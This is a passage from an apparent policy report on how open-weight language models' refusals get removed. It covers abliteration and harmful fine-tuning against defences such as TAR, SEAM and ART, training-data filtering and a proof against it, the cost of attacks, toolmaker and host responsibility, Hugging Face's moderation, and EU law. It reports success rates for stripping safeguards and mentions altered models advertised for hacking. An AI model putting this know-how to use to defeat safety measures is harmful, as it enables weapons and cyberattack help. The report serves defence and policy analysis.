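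CTRAP, the self-destructing method, was less successful at making the altered model useless to an attacker. On Zephyr under the strongest training, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while general ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. Zloczower and colleagues ran each test once, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### Methods that need no training

Most of these defences are meant to stop fine-tuning, but people can also remove refusals without it. Kuo and colleagues tried two well-known methods that involve no training, one of them abliteration, on models protected by TAR and SEAM. Their summary of the results is that harmful compliance rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows what abliteration did to Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests:

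| Requests | No special defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM barely helped, because its defence is triggered by fine-tuning and the model was not fine-tuned here. TAR seems to have done better, but its model was also less capable overall, scoring 47.4% on a general knowledge test on which the ordinary model scored 68.0%. The TAR figures are also inconsistent, as another table in the same paper gives 77% instead of 33% for what appears to be the same HarmBench test.

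These percentages describe a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With one setting chosen at random, the SEAM model complied with only about 4% or 5% of requests. When they used the setting that had worked best on a separate set of requests, it complied with 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. So a person who made a single blind attempt would usually fail where a specialist would succeed. A program that searched for good settings automatically would remove that difference.

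Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which applies TAR's idea to a different attack. During training, the software abliterates a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the copy becomes worse at producing harmful text. On a small Gemma model, ART cut compliance after abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On its own, ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, so the researchers combined it with TAR on Llama 3.1 8B. Compliance then fell from 99% to 67% after abliteration, and from 77% to 43% after fine-tuning. This was the best combination they found, but an attacker would still get many of the answers they wanted.

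*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three other models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. Both papers' results suggest that a developer who tests only against fine-tuning will overestimate how safe a model is. Tse and colleagues say that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes users could make, and they want developers to test against that whole range.

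### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All the defences described so far are meant to suppress what the model has already learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this approach.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered that text for biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for terms associated with the subject. It flagged documents with two or more such terms and kept the rest, which were more than 90% of the total. In one version, a small AI model then read some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless. The strictest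 version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the harder of two versions of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

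The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods that developers can apply after the original training. They compared filtering mainly with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. They left out TAR, partly because of its cost and poor results in earlier tests.

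Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid circuit breaking. This helps no-code users because, although harmless training may still weaken a filtered model's refusals, it won't teach the model virology.

### What filtering can't do

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and gave them to the models, each with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that people who can find the right paper could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. It could still help a reader who can't follow the paper alone.

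Filtering training data seems to work on facts but not on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a developer can remove it, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help from almost any kind of text. Filtering therefore offers little protection against an altered model that encourages someone to carry out an attack or writes abusive messages. It has also worked poorly for some narrow scientific topics, according to Casper and colleagues, and failed in the version OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

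Hacking is probably the hardest dangerous skill to filter out, because removing the knowledge behind it would make a model worse at programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. TAR's good cybersecurity scores don't show that it solved the problem, because they came from multiple-choice questions rather than attempted break-ins. Filtering text also can't prevent a model from later learning to hack through practice, which is largely how GLM-5.3 became good at it.

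The experiment was small by current standards. Its models were far less capable than the best open models and had not been trained as chatbots. Casper and colleagues note that a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, or work out the missing facts from harmless ones. Filtering also can't help with models that people have already downloaded, so it reduces risk only to the extent that future open models would otherwise be more dangerous than the unfiltered ones already available.

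### The challenge to Deep Ignorance

Resistance to relearning is a matter of speed. If $L(\theta_t)$ is the model's error on the dangerous material after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, the recovery time is

$$\tau = \min\{t : L(\theta_t) \leq \epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is an error low enough for the attacker's purposes. Filtering is supposed to make $\tau$ large by ensuring that the model starts with no relevant knowledge.

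Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information from a model does not guarantee that it will resist tampering. Two sets of weights can give identical answers to every question and still learn at different speeds, so the information a model contains at release can't guarantee how long it will take to learn something new. As an example, the researchers built a simple model that contained no information about the answers but learned them in one step.

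Rosati and colleagues then tested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance* with a fine-tuning run of 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the biology questions used for training, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. After a change that took little compute and didn't affect its answers, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one had. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

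That conclusion goes further than their results. On questions the models hadn't trained on, the same change raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, but the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 6, and with only three runs of each model, most of the remaining gap could still be real. The test also ran for far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Rosati and colleagues have established that a specialist may be able to remove much of the delay cheaply. A no-code user wouldn't think of trying this unless someone built the technique into a program.

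Other research tries to directly control what a model can learn later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method that is meant to stop a model from acquiring a chosen ability, even from new, clean training data, while leaving it useful for other work. This goal is more ambitious than protecting refusals, and the October proof is a reason to test any such method against attackers who adapt.

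### Nobody has tested beginners

These studies used automated attacks run by researchers, who usually searched for the settings that did the most harm. None gave a defended model to a beginner with a no-code tool. The attacks are the right test of whether a defense can stop a specialist, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop a beginner who starts a run without tuning the settings.

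The closest substitute is a weakened attack that Hossain and colleagues tried, which lasted at most 64 steps and used training data in which only 2% of examples were harmful. They tuned two defences against it. One, Booster, reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. The other, a version of TAR, reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model. The same defences failed against the full attack, with harmfulness of at least 0.82 in every case. So a defence that fails against a serious attack can still stop a weak one. But the weakened attack resembles accidental contamination of a dataset more than a beginner's deliberate attempt, since anyone trying to remove refusals would presumably use more than 2% harmful examples.

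Beginners may also fail when the developer has done nothing to make the model resist alteration. When Hossain and colleagues stopped requiring an attacked model to keep its abilities, some of the most "harmful" results came from models that had become nearly useless. Qwen3 8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A specialist would notice the damage and start again with gentler settings, but a beginner might assume the attack had worked because the model had stopped refusing.

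The gardening experiment proposed earlier, in which people try to remove harmless refusals, could include a defended model. If beginners failed much more often on it than on an undefended model, the defence would be worth having even though specialists could beat it. The researchers should let some participants use coding agents, because an agent can keep trying different settings when a person might get bored and stop.

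### What a delay is worth

A defence that only delays alteration makes it more expensive. Leaving aside the person's own time, the cost of altering a model by fine-tuning is roughly

$$\text{cost} = D + cN$$

where $D$ is the cost of the training data, $N$ the number of steps and $c$ the cost of each step. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. At $3 an hour for each processor, that is about $100, or one cent a step. A defence that increased $N$ from 500 to 5,000 would therefore add only $45 to the bill. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

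Raising $D$ is more promising. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't much, and expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The biology, chemistry and hacking materials behind their test cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they say that collecting suitable training data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help. No-code tools do little to reduce that cost.

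For refusals, $D$ is close to zero, because abliteration needs no example answers. Refusals are therefore harder to protect than gaps in a model's knowledge. Even the data needed to fill those gaps only has to be paid for once, because other people can download the resulting model.

A delay therefore helps most when the user wouldn't simply download an altered copy that someone else has shared. This includes users who want a private variant that nobody has published, and users who aren't trying to defeat the safeguard but could remove it by accident, since they will stop after a fairly short run of training. A delay of weeks before the first altered copy appeared would also give people who defend computer systems time to find and fix flaws using the new model, but the defences tested so far have delayed alteration by only minutes or hours.

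## Whether toolmakers are responsible for what users do

A toolmaker can have a duty to take precautions against misuse without being to blame for every crime a user commits. The extent of that duty depends mainly on what the tool is for and how much control the maker keeps over it. Developers of training software for beginners should warn users that training can weaken a model's refusals, and should provide a test for this. People who build programs to remove refusals bear more responsibility, as do companies that distribute the resulting models. Of these two groups, only the companies can still do much to prevent harm, because the programs have already been widely copied.

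### The argument for responsibility

The argument rests on the ordinary idea that people should take reasonable steps to reduce serious harm that others do with their work, if they can foresee the harm and their work contributes to it. Toolmakers who meet these conditions therefore owe the public whatever reasonable precautions are available. A maker who has taken all of them has done enough, even if a user later does something terrible.

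Misuse of a refusal-removal program is easy to foresee. Alice found a user recommending one on a cybercrime forum, and Weidmann himself accepts that criminals use altered models. The maker of a general training program can predict only that someone will misuse it. In *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), the director of Tech Against Terrorism says his organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant. He doesn't say how many involved altered models, so the count is much better evidence that people misuse AI than that they misuse fine-tuning software.

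Technology with both good and harmful uses is often called dual-use. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, point out that scientists facing this dilemma usually intend only good, and that it comes from what other people might do. John Forge's *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2010) defines an item as dual-use if there is a high enough risk that people could make a weapon with it, even though weapons are not its intended or main purpose.

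LlamaFactory's main purpose is clearly harmless. A refusal-removal program is harder to classify because it exists to get answers that the model's developer decided to withhold. Some of those answers are about weapons, although making weapons isn't the program's purpose.

### The user's free choice

When a fine-tuning program contributes to a crime, a person still chose to commit it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, we don't usually say that someone who acted earlier caused it. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) similarly make users "solely responsible" for what they post.

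This explains why the user is the main wrongdoer, but it doesn't show that the toolmaker did nothing wrong. Hart and Honoré themselves accepted that people can be responsible for giving others an opportunity to do harm. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open hasn't burgled the house, but the owner has a fair complaint against the sitter. Terms of service can't settle whether the toolmaker is responsible, because the victim of a misused model never agreed to them.

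The house-sitter had promised to look after the house, but a toolmaker has promised strangers nothing, so a landlord may be a better comparison. In a July 2026 letter to Hugging Face about sexual deepfakes (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cited an article on the "landlords of creativity", which argues that whoever controls the infrastructure of generative AI is in a position to limit misuse and should take reasonable steps after learning of it. That argument fits a company that hosts models on its own servers, but it fits poorly with a programmer who gave away some code two years ago and can't get it back.

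The objection from free choice doesn't apply when a user accidentally removes a model's refusals. A clinic that trains a chatbot on its records hasn't chosen to make the chatbot less safe and may not know it has done so. The toolmaker is well placed to warn the clinic, and a warning doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

### If someone else would do it anyway

Toolmakers can also say that withdrawing their program would change nothing, since users would switch to another. Jonathan Glover argued against this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that tiny contributions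 to a harm still count.

His example applies well to a series of tools that each make misuse slightly easier, but less well to interchangeable tools, because removing one of those leaves the total harm unchanged. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) addresses that case by arguing that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it whatever difference they made. This would cover someone who uploads a model to help people break into computers, but not the maintainer of a training library, who isn't taking part in any such project. "Someone else would do it" is therefore a much better defence for makers of general tools than for people who share a harmful purpose.

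Whether removal tools make a difference is partly a factual question. They have clearly increased the supply of altered models, but it is less clear that they have increased harm, because developers' use of altered models was already rising.

Hadley offers evidence on a related excuse, that a search engine would have provided the same information. His organisation asked 27 models for help with terrorism and compared some of the answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. But only two of the 27 had been altered, so at least 13 of those 15 still had their safeguards. The result undermines the excuse for AI models in general, but it also suggests that people could get some of this help without a tool that removes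 safeguards.

The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests, while the full set of models refused 57% outright. Each model got only one chance to answer, so a persistent user could probably have got more help from the models with safeguards, which would have narrowed the difference.

### What precautions cost other users

Precautions can obstruct people who are trying to prevent harm. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 cyberattack on it. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, explains that analysing the attack meant submitting large volumes of real attack material, and advises security teams to set up their own open model before they need it.

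Toolmakers have good reason not to put a crude filter on every tool, but some precautions burden legitimate users far more than others. Suppose a training service has 100,000 legitimate users and 20 who intend serious harm. An identity check drives away 2,000 of the legitimate users (2%) and five of the dangerous ones, or 400 legitimate users for each dangerous one. The check would be a serious mistake if the five wanted to send spam, but probably worthwhile if they were planning a massacre. It is less worthwhile if they move to another service.

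If 100,000 people each spent five seconds reading an on-screen warning, the total would be about 139 hours. The warning would be worth that time if it prevented even a few schools and clinics from releasing a chatbot that no longer refused harmful requests.

The loss of privacy from screening is harder to measure. A service has to read training data to screen it, and many people use local software because nobody else can read their data. A local program would be much less useful to a hospital if it had to send its data away for checking.

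### General libraries and graphical trainers

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributes and knows, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Toolmakers' responsibility also depends on what they still control, because they can't owe precautions they have no power to take. Their earnings matter too, because a company that profits from a risky product can better afford to make it safer.

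The maker of a general training library wants programmers to be able to train any kind of model, including ones that forecast the weather or read X-rays. The maker knows that some misuse will occur but not where, usually earns nothing directly from the code, and has no control over a copy after someone downloads it. Forcing a safety check on every user would make little sense, because most of the models don't refuse requests to begin with. The maker can reasonably provide clear documentation explaining that training can remove a model's refusals, along with an optional test that checks chatbots for this loss.

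Graphical trainers such as LlamaFactory and Unsloth Studio have equally harmless purposes, but their makers designed them for people who may never have trained a model and may not know that harmless data can weaken refusals. That gives the makers a stronger duty to warn. LlamaFactory came from university researchers, while Unsloth is a company that presumably benefits from the popularity of its free program. Neither can control what people do on their own computers, but both choose the default settings and what appears on the screen. They could easily set conservative defaults and add a short safety test at the end of training.

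A built-in test for refusals would also help beginners who want to remove them, since they currently have trouble checking whether they have succeeded. The test would be less useful for this if it showed a plain warning instead of a detailed score. The remaining help is small because anyone can type in a few forbidden questions, so the benefit to honest users seems to outweigh it.

### Why local precautions can be removed

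A safety check in a local program is a few lines of code running on the user's computer. If the program is open source, anyone can delete those lines, and the licence allows them to publish the result. Training doesn't involve the original maker's server, so the maker can't use it to block the new version. Casper and colleagues similarly call the filters that developers release alongside open models "trivial" for users to disable.

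Few beginners would edit the code themselves, but they could download a version that a programmer had published without the check, or ask a coding agent to delete it. Keeping the code secret would slow this down, but a hospital could then no longer inspect the code to confirm that the software isn't sending its records anywhere.

Precautions in local software mainly help people who don't want to get around them, such as users who might otherwise remove a model's safeguards by accident. These precautions may also deter someone acting on impulse, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

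### Hosted fine-tuning services

A company that trains models on its own servers has far more control than the maker of a tool that users run themselves, such as LlamaFactory. Customers upload their data to the company, which also keeps the finished weights if the model is closed. It can inspect the data, test the trained model, refuse to release it and close the customer's account. It can also pay for checks out of the fees it charges. The company can't fairly claim that it has no way of knowing what its customers train, though its purpose may be as innocent as LlamaFactory's.

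When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that it would screen training data with its moderation system and GPT-4. According to its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI also tested the finished model for several kinds of unsafe behaviour and blocked it if it failed too often. Hugging Face's 2022 terms, which listed a hosted training service called AutoTrain, let the company suspend any account or remove any content it found concerning, but they did not describe any screening of training data.

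Screening training data stops people who upload openly harmful examples, probably including most beginners, but it is less reliable against specialists. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi et al., 2024) showed that training data can do harm even when each example looks innocent. Testing the finished model catches some of what screening misses, as well as accidental loss of safeguards.

A fine-tuning service that lets customers download the finished weights can check them only before the download. A customer can download a model that passed every test and then remove its refusals outside the service.

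### Tools built to remove refusals

Weidmann intends users to remove refusals, though he doesn't intend them to hurt anyone. His program directly helps produce altered models and does little else, so the defences available to a general toolmaker are weak in his case. He can't say that removing refusals is an unexpected use of his product. Any good defence would have to be that people are entitled to unrestricted models, as he argues, or that the harm doesn't outweigh the benefits.

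He gives the program away, so he has no obvious financial motive. That makes him more sympathetic than a company selling an "unrestricted" model, but the program is no less useful to a criminal for being free.

The program's developer can take only limited precautions. He could have the program refuse to work on the most capable models, or preserve refusals about weapons and child abuse while removing the rest. Users could easily delete the first restriction. The second would be technically harder to implement, because abliteration relies on Arditi and colleagues' discovery that refusals of many kinds depend on one shared feature. He could also stop distributing the program, but he had the most control before he released it, and many other people now have copies of its code.

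Arditi's position is different because he was trying to explain refusals, not supply a way to remove them. But researchers, like toolmakers, still have to decide what precautions to take. Lermen and colleagues withheld their dataset and exact methods. It is reasonable to expect other researchers to do the same when these details would help attackers more than they would help anyone check the findings.

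### Hosts of altered models

A host doesn't alter the models and may not want anyone to misuse them. But it keeps control long after a toolmaker has lost it, because every download comes from its servers. It can see what uploaders write about their models and how often people download them. Anyone can report a model to the host, which then can't claim it didn't know. Most hosts also make money from their platforms, even if altered models bring in very little.

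Some hosts run models as well as store them, and Hugging Face listed two such services in its terms. Refusing to run altered copies of the largest models could be among the most effective precautions, because hardly anyone can run a model like GLM-5.3 at home. Hadley wants duties to extend along the whole supply chain. He singles out companies that run models for others, which he thinks could make proportionate checks on customers using altered models at scale. He describes the size of the newest models as "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because the barrier disappears once a company offers to run an altered copy for anyone with an account.

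Nobody has tested most of the possible precautions on real users, so the last two columns of this table are estimates:

| Precaution | Who could take it | Whom it would probably stop | Whom it wouldn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative default settings | Makers of libraries and trainers, hosted services | Some people who would weaken refusals by accident | Anyone who changes the settings |
| Safety test after training | Makers of trainers, hosted services | People who would release a weakened model unknowingly | Deliberate users of local software |
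| Screening training data | Hosted services | People who upload openly harmful examples | Specialists who disguise their data, users of abliteration |
| Labels on altered models | Removal tools, hosts | People who would download one by mistake | People looking for one, who may find it faster |
| Restricted access | Hosted services, hosts | Impulsive users and those afraid of being identified | People who lie or find another copy |
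| Refusing to run altered models | Hosts and other companies that run models | People without powerful hardware | Well-funded groups, customers of other companies |
| Removal | Hosts | People who look in only one place | Anyone who kept a copy or knows another host |

Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many hands, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. One person may release a model, another remove its refusals, a third compress it and a fourth build an application with it. Each can point to the others. Assigning each precaution to whoever can take it most effectively avoids having to divide up the blame first. By that standard, hosts should do more than most toolmakers even though they intend less than some of them. (What the law requires of each is a separate question.)

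### Hugging Face's rules and its record

Hugging Face fills three of these five roles because it publishes training libraries, provides hosted training and hosts altered models. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the central value of the platform's content rules, covering both what users see and how content represents people. Consent is a good basis for banning sexual deepfakes, but it gives little guidance about an altered text model, where the person at risk is usually neither a user of the site nor the subject of the content.

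Hugging Face's rules on hacking are more specific. It prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content meant to generate malicious code, according to a copy archived in May 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Another clause, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires uploaders to minimise the risk of people using their models to generate child sexual exploitation or "pro-terror" material. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, labels this a duty for Australian users. Someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals before uploading it would struggle to show that they had complied.

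Hugging Face has the right to remove anything it finds concerning, and a further clause recorded by ConductAtlas lets it moderate new kinds of content as machine learning advances. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists milder options: a button for reporting models, a tag for violent or sexual content, licences that promote responsible use, and research into which models people are most likely to misuse.

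Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly for years. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models for making sexual images of celebrities after the publication sent it links to them.

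In July 2026 AI Forensics published its findings on image tools that would undress people. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Hassan's letter followed two days later and that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French bodies. According to the Joint Economic Committee letter, Hugging Face had reportedly admitted to a "gap" in the safeguards of some tools but said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible, and Hassan asked whether the company had tried.

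AI Forensics responded to the problem in August with a prototype for finding tools that can produce such images. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face had another workable precaution available. It doesn't disprove the company's statement, because testing a tool once is different from scanning everything it produces.

### The October removal

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. This appeared to be a straightforward use of the rule against content designed for unauthorised access. But Stokel-Walker found in November that many similar models were still available. The same uploader was offering another altered copy of GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions. By the uploader's own account, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A GLM-5.3 derivative from a different account was advertised for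 offensive hacking, and its makers claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware and software that records what people type.

Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. It may remove only models whose makers advertise them for attacks, since removing refusals doesn't prove that a model is meant for hacking. That would explain why the company left up the uploader's other copy, but not why it left up the model advertised with ransomware, which seems to break such a rule more clearly than the one it removed. The company may instead have acted on a complaint about one model and not looked for others.

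A rule based on advertising is also easy to avoid, because an uploader can change the description without changing the weights. It still does some good by making such models harder for a beginner to find. But the danger comes from what the model can do once its refusals are gone, so a rule that considered both the model's abilities and the removal of its refusals would make more sense. Hugging Face could restrict altered copies of models above a certain level of ability in hacking or biology, and continue to allow small role-play models. Security researchers could apply for access to the restricted copies.

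The workload looks manageable. Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as altered in July, about 0.2% of the 3 million on the platform. Spending 15 minutes on each would take about 1,600 hours, less than one employee's working year. Untagged models would take longer to find, and uploaders might stop using the tags if doing so attracted scrutiny. An automatic test of whether models refuse harmful requests would help with both problems.

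According to WYSU, the *International AI Safety Report* says that hosts can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes", but warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public. A model trained on malware clearly fits that description, but an abliterated model may not, because it has had no extra training and may have no stated purpose.

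Removing models from one host also has limited effect. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. 404 Media reports that they began organising after early hints of the policy change and sped up once Civitai announced the ban. The announcement gave uploaders a short time before their models were deleted. Without notice, users would have saved fewer models, but the ban would have been less fair to people who had uploaded something harmless. Removing an altered GLM-5.3 also achieves less than removing an altered copy of a well-protected model, because Fasano and colleagues could usually get past the original GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques.

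On 3 September 2026, a month before the removal, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia could easily afford a proper review of altered models, which weakens any argument that moderation is too expensive. It also sells the processors that people use to train and run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the platform busy. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models "from every model builder", but it is unclear whether that includes people who remove the refusals from someone else's model.

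## What the law asks of toolmakers, hosts and people who alter models

The EU, the UK and the US appear to have no law that specifically forbids removing a text model's refusals or publishing a program that does it. However, the UK has made it a crime to supply tools for making sexual images of real people, and an EU ban on such tools took effect on 2 December 2026. In most other cases, courts would have to apply older laws on hacking, defective products and helping others to commit crimes.

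### When altering a model brings duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the developer that releases it. Providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law, though open-source releases are exempt from some of the paperwork. Providers of the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

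Someone who alters a model can become a provider too, under the test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, the alteration must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the alteration took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If people can't find or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

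A home user falls far below either threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 7.5 million tokens:

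$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (7.5 \times 10^{6}) = 3.6 \times 10^{17}$$

The threshold for becoming a provider is about 670,000 times this amount of computation. A graphics card doing 50 trillion operations a second would take about 150 years to reach it. The fallback threshold for ordinary models is lower, but still about 93,000 times the amount the user needs.

Specialists would also fall below the threshold. Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Even if each processor did a thousand trillion operations a second, that comes to about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a four-hundredth of the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk. Abliteration needs hardly any computing. A huge, harmless training run could therefore make someone a provider, while removing every refusal from a dangerous model would not, because the threshold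 measures the amount of computing.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify models become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and ties those circumstances to the one-third threshold. A regulator could still argue that removing refusals changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

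Training software is not a general-purpose model, so its maker has none of these duties. The Act does cover toolmakers in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that supplies tools for such a system must agree in writing to help the system's provider comply, but anyone who offers tools to the public under a free and open-source licence is exempt. Those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

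### The EU ban on nudification tools

The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Nobody may put such a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

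1. Its intended purpose is to produce this material.
2. It can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification", and it lacks reasonable safeguards against this.

An app sold for undressing people falls under the first case, and an ordinary image editor can fall under the second. Most of the editors AI Forensics tested undressed people on request, and anyone in the EU offering such an editor now needs safeguards such as refusal training or an output filter. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

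The law is less clear about publishing only a model's weights. The ban applies to AI "systems", and weights do nothing until other software runs them. The Swedish blogger Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, thinks that sharing weights may not fall under the ban, although he also argues that someone who trains an adapter to undress people is supplying a banned system. Lawmakers clearly considered open models, since the regulation's preamble mentions open-source releases when it discusses how developers should correct misuse. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

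Easy training tools make the phrase "significant technical modification" hard to apply. Training an adapter to depict a particular person is now quick and cheap. If courts consider that a minor modification, the developer of the original image model may have to guard against it; if they consider it significant, the developer is responsible only for what the model does as released. Better no-code tools could therefore increase developers' legal duties, even though the toolmakers have no new ones. A program that only trains models doesn't generate images, and the preamble says the ban shouldn't stop anyone from developing the technical ability to generate them.

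Alexandersson also says, probably wrongly, that a private person who makes such images on a home computer breaks the ban. The regulation prohibits use only by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a nude image from a colleague's photograph at home would more likely be prosecuted under national criminal law.

The ban doesn't clearly cover hosts either. It applies to putting a system on the market (which the Act defines as making it available for the first time), putting it into service and using it. A website that stores someone else's adapter may not do any of these. Its duties come mainly from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about but must act quickly once it does. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store,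 Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, but it did not announce a similar request to Hugging Face.

Campaigners disagree about how far the ban should go. Before lawmakers settled the text, AlgorithmWatch warned in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that a ban could go too far, particularly for open-source AI. The final wording partly addresses this concern by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how a developer releases a system. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) went further in *Targeted and Ignored*, recommending that the ban cover misuse of open-weight models and that hosts have a duty to check what they carry.

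It is too early to judge the results. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final guidelines could settle how the Commission will treat weights and adapters.

### Liability for defective software

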